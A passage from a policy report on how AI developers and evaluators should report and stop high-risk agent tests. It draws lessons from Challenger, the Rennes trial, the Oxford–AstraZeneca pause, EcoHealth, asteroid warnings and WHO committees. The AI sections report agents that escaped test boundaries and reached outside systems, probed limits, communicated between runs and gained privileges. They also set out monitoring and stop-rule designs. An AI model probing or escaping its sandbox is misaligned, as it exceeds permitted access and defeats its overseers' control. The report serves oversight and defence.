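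In a consortium, the evaluator may discover an incident before the developer does. The proposed reporting duty falls on the "frontier AI company", and it is unclear whether the developer's time limit for reporting would start when the evaluator learns of the incident. Members can settle part of this with a contract that requires the evaluator to tell the developer immediately and allows the evaluator to report directly if the developer does not.

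Recommendation 4 may matter more to evaluators than the penalties. It is based on Australia's existing "limited use" protections, which restrict the authorities' use of a company's voluntary disclosures against it in enforcement action. Near misses leave no victim to complain, so the government will mostly learn of them from people who were involved. Evaluators may fear their clients more than the regulator, so if the protections are extended to evaluators, they would also need to address confidentiality clauses.

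The toughest objection to the plan comes from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who argues that fines do not work on companies this rich and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. These companies could easily absorb a small fine. But executives who face prosecution may tell their staff to consult lawyers first, which would delay the warnings the government wants. The law can hold executives liable and still encourage early warnings if it punishes concealment and serious carelessness, and counts a prompt report in the company's favour.

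OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently choose whether to report breaches by their agents, and said they would welcome a duty to do so, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026). Their support makes sense because a clear rule would spare each company from deciding alone how much embarrassment to accept, and would hold its competitors to the same rule.

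The rule would apply to companies "when operating in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), but an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere. A foreign university or small evaluator with no business in the country might therefore have no duty to report anything.

Nobody is likely to be punished for the June incident. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. Their decision was not a finding that the access was lawful. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the incident.

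The review was a weak forum in Bovens's sense because Services Australia, the agency that suffered the breach, helped to carry it out alongside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and several other public bodies. The agency's staff had information the review needed, but they were also helping to examine why their own portal had failed. Publishing the findings, with security details removed, would let parliament and the public judge whether the government had been as strict with itself as with OpenAI.

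### A split of roles between developer and evaluator

Raftari proposes that every high-risk test should have four named roles. In a small team, one person may hold several roles, but everyone must know who holds each one. The last column applies the proposal to the seven-member example.

| Role | Who appoints the person | Main duty | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme owner | Developer | Answers for the test programme | A manager at the first developer |
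| Environment owner | Evaluator | Answers for the test environment | A manager at the evaluator |
| Security lead | Not specified | Checks that the agent cannot get out, and can stop the run | The evaluator's engineer on duty |
| Incident lead | Not specified | Coordinates warnings, evidence and repairs | Somebody on call at the first university |

Before a run, the owners would sign a record of the model's version, permitted targets, tools, network connections, time limit, stop conditions and responsible people. They would also test the boundary independently. In the Anthropic and Google cases, a simple check for a live internet connection would probably have revealed the problem.

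The contract would forbid real targets unless the parties had expressly approved them, set deadlines for reporting incidents, and require both sides to preserve evidence for a joint investigation. The developer would tell the evaluator what the model can do and recommend controls, but it would not decide the evaluator's conclusions. Organisations whose systems an agent reaches would have a role in the response, but they would not count as having agreed to the test.

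A serious gap in the proposal is that it does not specify who should employ the security lead, the person with the power to stop the run. A developer's employee might hesitate to interrupt a test that the launch depends on, while an evaluator's employee might worry about losing the client. In the example, the evaluator's engineer is still the better choice, as long as the contracts protect her and the software lets her stop the run. The scheme also needs the cloud host as a backup in case her command fails.

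Raftari also suggests setting two thresholds before the test begins. Let L be the estimated probability that an agent will cross the boundary within a given period, based on the warning signs so far. The system would then follow a simple rule:

- if L is at or above the stop threshold, it blocks the action and ends all related runs;
- if L is below the stop threshold but at or above the review threshold, it pauses the run until an independent reviewer has looked at it.

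The six warning signs are repeated failure at the task, probing of the boundary, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, a change in the agent's privileges, and a loss of monitoring. At least four had appeared at OpenAI before 10 July. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and nobody has measured how often harmless tests produce the same signs. The formula is a research proposal with no calibrated numbers, and Raftari acknowledges that the whole framework is untested.

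Members can use the idea without estimating L. They could agree to pause a run after one sign and to stop all runs after two signs from different runs. This rule would connect the alerts that OpenAI's teams failed to connect, but members would have to adjust it if it produced too many false alarms.

A person with the authority to stop a test may still be too slow. Suppose an agent can reach an outside machine 30 seconds after it finds a way out, an alert takes a minute to reach the engineer, and she needs two more minutes to understand it and give the command. She will stop the run two and a half minutes too late. The software therefore has to block any connection outside the agreed list by default, leaving her to handle cases where the list is wrong or the block fails. Asking her to approve each connection instead would work only if she had time to examine them. Raftari suggests mixing forbidden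 requests with real ones to see whether reviewers reject them.

The roles also need to cover the decision to restart. OpenAI's staff removed the compromised software after the June outage, but the agents resumed much the same behaviour once the tests were running again. Raftari would allow a restart only after the responsible team had found the underlying cause and an adversarial test had confirmed the repair. In the example, a restart could require signatures from both the security lead and the environment owner, and the first developer could argue for a restart but not order one.

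## How have research partners consulted one another when they had hours or days to decide?

In most of the 2026 AI incidents, the organisations involved conferred only after an agent had broken into something. In some older cases from spaceflight, drug testing and virology, the partners had at least a night to think, and either they or an inquiry later set out who knew what.

### Challenger, 27 January 1986

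The space shuttle took off using two solid rocket boosters, which NASA bought from Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between the boosters' segments. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. NASA planned to launch Challenger at 9:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

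NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors were at Level IV, and the managers of each part of the shuttle were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, was at Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening from testimony. Times are Eastern.

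- At about 2:30 pm, Thiokol's engineers in Utah met to discuss the forecast.
- At 5:45 pm, Thiokol told managers at NASA's Marshall centre, which oversaw the boosters, that the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood of Marshall heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to alert Aldrich.
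- At 8:45 pm, a larger teleconference began. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.
- At about 10:30 pm, Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and took thirty.
- At about 11 pm, Thiokol returned and recommended the launch.

The engineers' best evidence was the sooty black grease they had found between the rings after the launch at 53°F, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring. But they had also found some soot after a launch at 75°F, and the NASA side seized on this. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, because he still didn't have the test data he had been trying to get since October. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch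 rule the night before a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under it.

Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at 10:30 Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating it. In the private discussion, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the photographs and sketches again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

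Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He noticed the reversal only days afterwards. Nobody could have proved it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail even on the day of the launch, so a demonstration that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

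When Thiokol came back on the line, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol's engineers had lost the argument to their managers, and the NASA participants, who had been on mute, had not heard that argument. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call, and the NASA managers told him that the decision was not his concern.

At about 11:30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the seals. The written launch criteria covered the weather in the recovery area but set no limit for the temperature of the joints. Mulloy testified that the seals were a Level III issue and that Level III had resolved it. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director did not know before the launch that Thiokol had objected, or that Mulloy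 had waived a formal constraint on the seals for six flights in a row.

The countdown and fuelling had continued throughout. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the senior managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to more senior managers, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

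### Was it a failure of communication?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time a booster came back with damaged rings, engineers at NASA and Thiokol analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and the flights continued. They came to expect damage that would have alarmed them at first, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". During the teleconference, the NASA managers asked for the kind of quantitative evidence that everyone in the programme was used to providing. The engineers had a strong intuition and a few photographs, which made a weak case by the standards they shared with the managers.

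If Vaughan is right, telling Aldrich might not have saved the crew. He could have asked for the same numbers and got the same answer. The officials who testified that they would have stopped the launch said so after seven people had died, when it was hard to say anything else. The Rogers Commission's own chapter on the history of the joint supports part of her argument, because it describes how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

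Vaughan's account is less convincing about the half hour in which Thiokol changed its mind. The data did not change, and Hardy had just promised to respect a refusal. The commission's explanation, that Thiokol was anxious to please its customer, explains the change better, although Mason denied that the NASA managers' remarks had influenced him much.

The commission's explanation suggests giving engineers a direct line to the people at the top. That is much easier to set up than the remedy Vaughan's explanation suggests, which is to agree in advance how much evidence is enough to stop when data are scarce. Without that agreement, the people at the top will apply the same standards as everyone else.

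### One volunteer in hospital: Rennes, January 2016

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug that blocked an enzyme in the nervous system. The Portuguese company Bial owned it and sponsored its first trial in humans. Bial hired Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, to run the trial, so the two firms worked together much as an AI developer and an outside evaluator do. On 6 January 2016, Biotrial began giving a group of eight healthy volunteers a daily dose for ten days. Six received 50 mg of the drug and two received a placebo. The previous group had received 20 mg.

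France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, investigated. Its inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, established the following sequence:

- On Sunday 10 January, one volunteer felt unwell on and off during the day. At about 6:30 pm the other volunteers drew attention to his condition, and at 8:23 pm Biotrial's doctor on call asked for his transfer to Rennes University Hospital. Biotrial's letter to the hospital mentioned a possible link with the drug.
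- During the night, Biotrial's duty doctor refused to take him back if his scan was clear, because Biotrial could not monitor him properly.
- Early on Monday his condition worsened. His score on the Glasgow scale, which measures consciousness from 15 (fully alert) down to 3, fell from 14 at 5:12 am to 8 at 9:56.
- From 8 am on Monday, Biotrial gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. At about 9 am a Biotrial doctor rang the hospital for news.
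- On Monday afternoon, Bial and Biotrial agreed to suspend dosing.
- From Wednesday to Friday, the other five volunteers who had received the drug went into hospital. Four had serious neurological symptoms.
- On Thursday at 4:49 pm, Biotrial sent France's medicines regulator an urgent email describing the events, about 92 hours after the doctor had asked for the transfer.

The inspectors also record a Biotrial email of Wednesday 13 January about the decision to stop, but they date the formal report to Thursday. The first volunteer died on 17 January.

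The staff who gave the sixth dose knew that a colleague had sent a man to hospital. They told the inspectors that they had expected him to come back, that the hospital had not called, and that "nobody asked themselves the question". The trial's protocol did not prompt them to ask it. It had no rule for a single "serious" event, such as one that put someone in hospital, although the inspectors knew of other protocols for the same class of drug that did. It also had no rule for when to stop dosing within a group. It did require the firms to stop raising the dose if at least four of the eight volunteers suffered similar "severe" effects, meaning effects that prevented ordinary activities. As two of the eight were on placebo, this would normally mean four of the six on the drug.

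It was also unclear who should tell the regulator. The contract had Bial and Biotrial share most adverse-event tasks but did not divide the duty to report. The protocol required Biotrial to report unexpected serious reactions within seven days. French law also required the sponsor to report without delay any "new fact" affecting safety, but neither the contract nor the protocol mentioned that duty.

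### The inspectors' findings and the firms' defence

d'Autume and Duhamel concluded that the regulator had been entitled to authorise the trial and that the protocol broke no rules. They found three major failings, all of them after the first volunteer went to hospital:

1. Biotrial gave the next dose without finding out how he was.
2. It did not tell the other volunteers what had happened or ask whether they still consented.
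3. The firms informed the regulator late.

The IGAS inspectors held Bial partly responsible for the late report, and both Bial and Biotrial responsible for a dose increase they considered not cautious enough. According to IGAS's notes on the inquiry, both firms saw the findings in draft, so their replies are on record.

Biotrial contested all three failings. It argued that the law obliged the hospital's doctors to keep it informed, and that no rule required it to seek updates. It said it knew of no significant new medical information at 8 am, and that the law did not require fresh consent after every adverse event. It described Monday's suspension as only a precaution, since nobody had established that the drug was to blame, and concluded that it had no new safety fact to report. Bial said the inspectorate's interim report showed that Bial's protocol was lawful, according to Le Quotidien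 du Médecin's *Accident lors d'un test de médicament le fabricant portugais satisfait du rapport*.

The inspectors replied that Biotrial lacked information because it had not asked for any, and that Biotrial had itself raised a possible link with the drug in a letter on Sunday night. Thompson limits ignorance as an excuse in the same way, and Biotrial could have learned what it needed with one telephone call. Its better argument was that the reporting rules were vague. The inspectors largely conceded this, noting that the law required firms to report certain reactions "without delay" but also allowed them seven or fifteen days.

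The sixth dose can't have harmed the man who died, because he was already in hospital, but whether it made the others worse is unknown. A committee of experts set up by the regulator thought the drug's own toxicity was the most likely cause. Its chairman said the firms had broadly followed the rules but had several times forgotten "common sense" ones (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique de Rennes le rapport final désigne la toxicité*). Biotrial kept its authorisation. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the inspectors did not consider the failings serious enough to suspend it. In June 2016 the Paris prosecutor announced a judicial investigation for involuntary homicide against unnamed persons.

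The hospital and the firms also had trouble sharing information. Biotrial had sent a summary of the trial to the hospital's intensive care unit six months earlier, and the unit's secretariat had filed it. The emergency doctors who received the first patient on a Sunday night didn't have it. Later, the hospital refused to give Bial and Biotrial the patients' records, citing medical confidentiality, which left the two firms trying to report on symptoms they could not examine. The inspectors did not criticise the refusal, because dosing had stopped and the agreements between Biotrial and the hospital did not specify what they should exchange.

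### The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, September 2020

The University of Oxford and the drug company AstraZeneca developed a COVID-19 vaccine together. Oxford sponsored the trial in Britain, and AstraZeneca sponsored a separate one in the United States. In early September 2020, about a week after the American trial started, a British participant developed unexplained neurological symptoms that suggested transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord.

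On 6 September the partners stopped vaccinating in every country but kept monitoring the roughly 18,000 people who had already had an injection. The public found out two days later, when the medical news site STAT reported the pause. An independent committee and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, reviewed the case. On 12 September the MHRA confirmed that it was safe to continue, and Oxford resumed. Oxford also gave participants a revised information sheet, which explained that volunteers had developed unexplained neurological symptoms and that reviewers either thought a link with the vaccine unlikely or lacked the evidence to be certain. The volunteers in Rennes had received no such explanation before their sixth dose.

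The American trial restarted on 23 October, 47 days after the pause, although the same illness had stopped the British trial for only six days. The main reason for the difference is legal. A sponsor can stop a trial everywhere by telling its staff to stop, but it needs each country's regulator to agree before restarting there, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not simply adopt the MHRA's conclusion. The MHRA had also supervised the British trial since the spring and was dealing with a British patient, while the FDA had to assess an illness in a foreign trial that another organisation had sponsored. AstraZeneca said that the FDA reviewed safety data from all the trials worldwide before agreeing to the restart.

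AstraZeneca may have been partly to blame for the delay. The New York Times reported in December 2020 that company representatives had spoken to the FDA about the vaccine on 8 September without mentioning that the company had paused the trials two days earlier, and that it was then slow to supply the evidence the FDA wanted. If so, its poor consultation with the FDA added weeks to the delay, although it had consulted the regulator in the patient's country well.

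Neither regulator found the cause. When Oxford and its partners published their first results that December, they still classed the illness as possibly related to the vaccine. A rough calculation shows why one case could justify a pause but not settle the question. Suppose that five people per million develop transverse myelitis each year, and that the trials had followed 18,000 people for two months on average. The expected number of cases without any effect of the vaccine would be

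18,000 × (2/12) × 5/1,000,000 = 0.015.

The partners would have paused for many other rare illnesses too, so one case is less alarming than it looks against an expectation of 0.015. If there were 50 such illnesses, each as rare as this one and independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one case by coincidence would be 1 − e^(−50 × 0.015), or about 53%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that partners in a large trial should expect to pause for a coincidental illness, and should plan the trial so that it can continue afterward.

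### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York, had a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study bat coronaviruses. It passed about $600,000 of this on to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China as a subaward. Some experiments in Wuhan combined the spike protein of one bat virus with the rest of another to find out whether the resulting virus could infect human cells.

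In 2016 NIH staff worried that such a combination might turn out more dangerous than the original. EcoHealth proposed a limit, and NIH made it a condition of the grant. If a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, or

log₁₀(growth of new virus ÷ growth of parent) > 1,

EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and tell NIH at once. On paper this arrangement was better than Bial and Biotrial's, because it had a numerical trigger, an automatic stop and a named recipient for the report.

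The researchers infected mice that carried the human version of the receptor the viruses use. Early in the experiment, mice infected with some of the combined viruses had far more than ten times as much viral genetic material in their lungs as mice infected with the parent strain. In a later experiment, mice infected with one combined virus became sicker. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not reported this second finding right away, although its grant required it to.

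EcoHealth disagreed. It said that it had included the early data in its annual report of April 2018, and that NIH had read the report without raising any concern. It also argued that the researchers had counted copies of genetic material, not live virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The condition did not specify how or when to measure growth, or whether to measure it in cells or animals, so both readings were possible. But its purpose was to get NIH's opinion quickly on this kind of result. EcoHealth could have stopped, sent the data separately and asked, which would have taken little effort. NIH could also have noticed the figures in 2018.

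The next annual report was due in September 2019, but EcoHealth didn't submit it until August 2021. EcoHealth said NIH's computer system had locked it out, which NIH said it could not confirm. NIH didn't follow up until nearly two years after the due date, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023). In *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), the inspector general of NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), found that neither organisation had supervised the grants properly. The audit called NIH's failure "particularly concerning" because NIH had previously raised concerns with EcoHealth about this research, according to a letter from Senator Ernst's office.

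The audit also criticised how NIH ended the grant. NIH terminated it in April 2020, soon after President Trump suggested that the pandemic had come from the Wuhan laboratory. NIH gave no valid reason and omitted the required information on how to appeal, according to the news report *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*. NIH later reinstated the grant but suspended it, and asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks, which it never got. In 2023 the department barred the institute from American funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and in January 2025 barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

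These penalties came too late to influence any experiment. They are also not evidence about the origin of COVID-19. NIH stated that the viruses in these experiments were too genetically distant from the pandemic virus to have become it.

### American rules on foreign partners since 2025

NIH had already tightened its rules because of the Wuhan case. From 2024, American recipients had to get their foreign partners to agree to provide copies of laboratory notebooks and data at least once a year. Recipients were still responsible for getting these copies, as EcoHealth had been.

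On 1 May 2025, NIH announced that it would stop making awards that included a subaward to a foreign organisation until it had a new system. Under that system, which it presented in September 2025, a foreign partner in a new project would receive its own award from NIH, linked to the American one, so that NIH could track the money and deal with each partner directly. An executive order of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate. Institutions that broke the order's rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

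Separate awards should remove one kind of delay, because a partner with its own award has its own duty to answer. In the Wuhan case, NIH could put questions to EcoHealth, EcoHealth could pass them to Wuhan, and each could say it was waiting for the next. Separate awards do less to prevent other delays. NIH had direct authority over EcoHealth and still failed to notice a late report, and a foreign laboratory that refuses to share its notebooks with an American partner may also refuse NIH. The 2025 pause also harmed ordinary collaborations, such as studies of malaria or tuberculosis, that must take place where the patients are.

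### Why did the vaccine pause work?

| Case | What happened to the work during the consultation | What would have changed that | When the body above the partners heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Countdown and fuelling continued | Thiokol maintaining its objection | Levels I and II heard after the accident |
| Rennes | Biotrial gave the next scheduled dose | An agreement between Bial and Biotrial, which came that afternoon | 3–4 days after the first volunteer went to hospital |
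| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Vaccinations stopped in every country | Each regulator's agreement to restart | Britain's regulator cleared a restart within 6 days; the FDA reportedly heard late |
| EcoHealth | Work on the viruses continued | EcoHealth judging that a virus had passed the limit | April 2018 for the first data, August 2021 for the rest |

Oxford and AstraZeneca stopped before they knew whether the vaccine was to blame and had to persuade someone else that it was safe to resume, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to persuade their customer that it was unsafe to go ahead. In Rennes, nobody had to make either case before staff gave the volunteers a scheduled dose, because Bial and Biotrial had not yet talked. The two companies agreed to suspend dosing within a day of the first volunteer's transfer, which is not slow for companies in different countries, but the dose had already been given.

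The Rennes trial is the fairest comparison with the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine trial, because both cases began with one sick volunteer and an uncertain cause. Biotrial, which ran the Rennes trial, was experienced and had many written procedures, but inspectors could not find one that covered what to do with the remaining volunteers when one went to hospital. Oxford and AstraZeneca had a standard review process that began by pausing the trial, so their staff did not have to devise one during the emergency.

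EcoHealth's grant shows that an automatic stop is not enough. The people who wanted to continue the experiments also judged whether the trigger had been reached, and the trigger was vague enough for them to decide that it had not. In the vaccine trial, the trigger was an unexplained serious illness, which is much harder to dispute, and independent reviewers could see the evidence within days.

The vaccine partners had other advantages. They had worldwide attention, regulators gave their case priority, and a week's pause did not endanger anyone already in the trial. One success is not enough to tell how much each of these mattered. A delay would also have done little harm to NASA, at least at first. At 5:45 pm, Thiokol first proposed waiting until noon or the afternoon. By 10 pm it was proposing a minimum temperature for every launch, and the NASA managers were arguing about a delay until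 April.

The six days in Britain were useful because doctors and regulators spent them examining the patient's case. NASA and Thiokol had about 12 hours between the end of their teleconference and the Challenger launch, but the managers spent none of that time on the seals. Waiting alone would not have saved Challenger, since it was still far too cold when the shuttle launched at 11:38, after a two-hour delay.

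## How well have standing expert groups advised in an emergency?

Everyone on the Challenger teleconference worked for NASA or its contractor. Partners that close to a decision can ask outside experts for advice, but in an emergency this works only if someone has already chosen the experts and knows how to reach them. Space agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) have such arrangements. Italy had one when tremors shook the city of L'Aquila in 2009, and the experts were later put on trial. In 2012 influenza researchers paused some of their own experiments after an American advisory board objected to publishing two of them.

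### How the asteroid warning system works

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had passed Earth two days earlier and would return on 22 December 2032. Later measurements put its diameter at about 60 metres (IAWN, *2024 YR4*), large enough to devastate a city.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a group of observatories and orbit specialists that NASA coordinates and the United Nations endorses. Three centres, at NASA, at the European Space Agency and in Italy, separately calculate the probability of an impact and compare their results. If the probability exceeds 1% and the object is larger than about 10 metres, IAWN must issue a warning, which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes on to member states.

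The warning also goes to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where space agencies discuss whether to send a spacecraft to study or deflect the asteroid. SMPAG's own threshold is an impact probability above 1% and a diameter above 50 metres. Both groups only advise, and governments and space agencies decide whether to launch a mission.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the response from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. Borzych was an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the NASA office he was reviewing, so his praise is less useful than his chronology of events.

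| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1% | The three centres agreed that the asteroid had crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issued its first formal warning outside an exercise |
| 30 January | 1.3% | The UN office informed member states |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG met and decided it was too early to act |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG called it premature to recommend missions |
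| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaked (ESA's figure was 2.8%) |
| 20–21 February | Below 1% | New observations ruled out most of the dangerous orbits |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

The warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), is two pages of text. It gave the probability, the date and the likely damage, which could extend 50 km from the impact. It also told governments when to expect better information, and said the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall back below 1%. According to IAWN (2025), its steering committee agreed on 4 February to write again if the probability rose above 10%, if it fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. Governments therefore did not have to interpret every change in the figure.

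### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Astronomers cannot measure an orbit exactly, so they calculate a long, thin region in which the asteroid could be on the date of the possible impact. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers, weighted towards the likelier positions. New observations shrink the region. While Earth is still inside it, Earth covers a growing share, so the probability rises even though the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the region no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood.

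A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the asteroid's position along the region follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred at a distance d from Earth, and that Earth presents a target of width w. As long as w is much smaller than σ, the probability of an impact is approximately

P = w ÷ (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/2σ²).

Let w be 17,000 km, which is Earth's diameter plus an allowance for its gravity, and let d be 280,000 km, close to the value from the latest orbit.

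| Uncertainty, σ | Probability of an impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.7% |
| 500,000 km | 1.2% |
| 280,000 km | 1.5% |
| 140,000 km | 0.7% |
| 70,000 km | 0.003% |

The probability peaks when σ equals d. Halving the uncertainty twice more cuts the probability by a factor of about 450. The real peak was higher, partly because the centre of the region also moved as observations came in.

A rise in an asteroid's estimated chance of impact is no reason to expect further rises. If the forecasts are well calibrated, an asteroid with a 1.3% chance of impact has at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10%. Otherwise, more than 1.3% of such asteroids would eventually hit. But this reassurance depends on well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable equations for what an AI agent will do next, so an evaluator whose estimate of the danger keeps rising should not assume that it will fall sharply.

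### Was the planning group right to wait?

SMPAG only monitored and discussed the asteroid, even though its impact probability had crossed the 1% threshold and it was probably large enough to qualify. At that threshold, SMPAG had to consider the case but did not have to recommend a mission. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until at least April, and Borzych reports that NASA expected to lose little time by waiting until then.

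Waiting may have been riskier than that. NASA engineers later worked out that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory launch in December 2025 and reach the asteroid in February 2027, but the engineer who led the analysis said that nobody could currently prepare such a mission so quickly. If so, losing another three months would have mattered. The decision to wait looks wise because the asteroid turned out to be harmless. Some NASA teams had informally begun to study possible missions anyway, which cost little and would have saved time if the asteroid had been dangerous.

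The system also missed an early chance to measure the asteroid's orbit. Radar can do this extremely accurately, but only while an asteroid is close. The only suitable radar still working could have observed this one until about 29 December, and an infrared telescope in Hawaii could have done so until 2 January. Neither team learned of the danger in time, because there was no automatic alert and the formal warning came a month later. In April 2025 IAWN tried out an automatic alert for another asteroid at a much lower level of risk. This change is sensible because requesting an extra night of telescope observation needs far less justification than alarming governments.

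Having three centres helped in January, when wildfires closed NASA's centre in California. One of its analysts kept working from Idaho, and the two European centres could check his results. Public communication also went fairly well, although one newspaper redrew a map of the possible impact zone to include several countries outside it.

After the danger to Earth had passed, the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. This was higher than the peak chance for Earth, but IAWN had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts, even though debris could threaten satellites. Ground-based telescopes could not settle the question until 2028. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026 that reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 32. They showed that the asteroid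 will miss, passing about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. Three groups analysed the images separately and got consistent positions.

### WHO Emergency Committees

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country and let WHO's director-general declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that threatens to spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. For each event, the director-general chooses an Emergency Committee from a roster of experts, normally including one nominated by the affected country. The committee advises on whether the event is an emergency and what governments should do. The director-general then decides and issues recommendations, which governments can ignore.

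The regulations list criteria for an emergency but have no numerical trigger like IAWN's 1%. The committee also cannot call its own meetings, so it advises only when the director-general asks.

In 2014 WHO took too long to declare the Ebola epidemic an emergency. It publicly reported an outbreak in Guinea on 23 March, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, then director-general, convened a committee on 6 August. Within two days it agreed unanimously that the epidemic was an emergency, and she declared one on 8 August, 138 days after the first report. By then countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. Internal emails later published by the Associated Press show that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June but worried about antagonising the affected countries. An independent panel that reviewed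 WHO's response in 2015 found the delay unjustifiable.

The experts cannot be blamed for not meeting when nobody had convened them. Chan's caution followed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when WHO declared an emergency and critics accused it of exaggerating after the pandemic proved milder than many had feared. It is unclear how many of the epidemic's 11,000 deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented, because treatment centres and staff were slow to arrive even after August.

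### A divided committee

On 22 and 23 January 2020 a World Health Organization committee split about evenly on whether a new coronavirus in China was an international emergency. China had reported 557 cases and 17 deaths, and several members thought it was too early to declare one. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared an emergency anyway but chose to wait. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had confirmed 7,711 cases, almost 14 times as many, partly because it was finding cases that had already existed. The committee now supported a declaration, and Tedros made it that day.

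The members who wanted to wait had little evidence of spread outside China, and it would be unfair to judge them by the millions of deaths that followed. An international panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so the week's delay may have mattered less than it seems. The committee complained that it had to choose between an emergency and no emergency, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

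In 2022 Tedros declared mpox an emergency although most of the committee advising him opposed it. Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, was spreading in countries where it had rarely appeared before. The committee advised against a declaration in June. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against a declaration and six in favour. Tedros declared the emergency two days later, when countries had reported about 16,000 cases. He argued that the disease was spreading quickly in ways that scientists poorly understood. Opponents pointed out that few patients had died, and some feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients.

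Cases fell later that year, and WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. Vaccination, changes in behaviour and immunity all helped, and some of this would have happened without Tedros's decision, so the fall in cases does not prove that he was right. But WHO published the arguments on both sides, and anyone who disagreed with the decision knew that he had made it. In Bovens's terms, he was an actor whom WHO's member states could question. A rule requiring consensus would have given the decision to nine hesitant advisers, who would not have had to answer for it.

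### The amended regulations and Ebola in 2026

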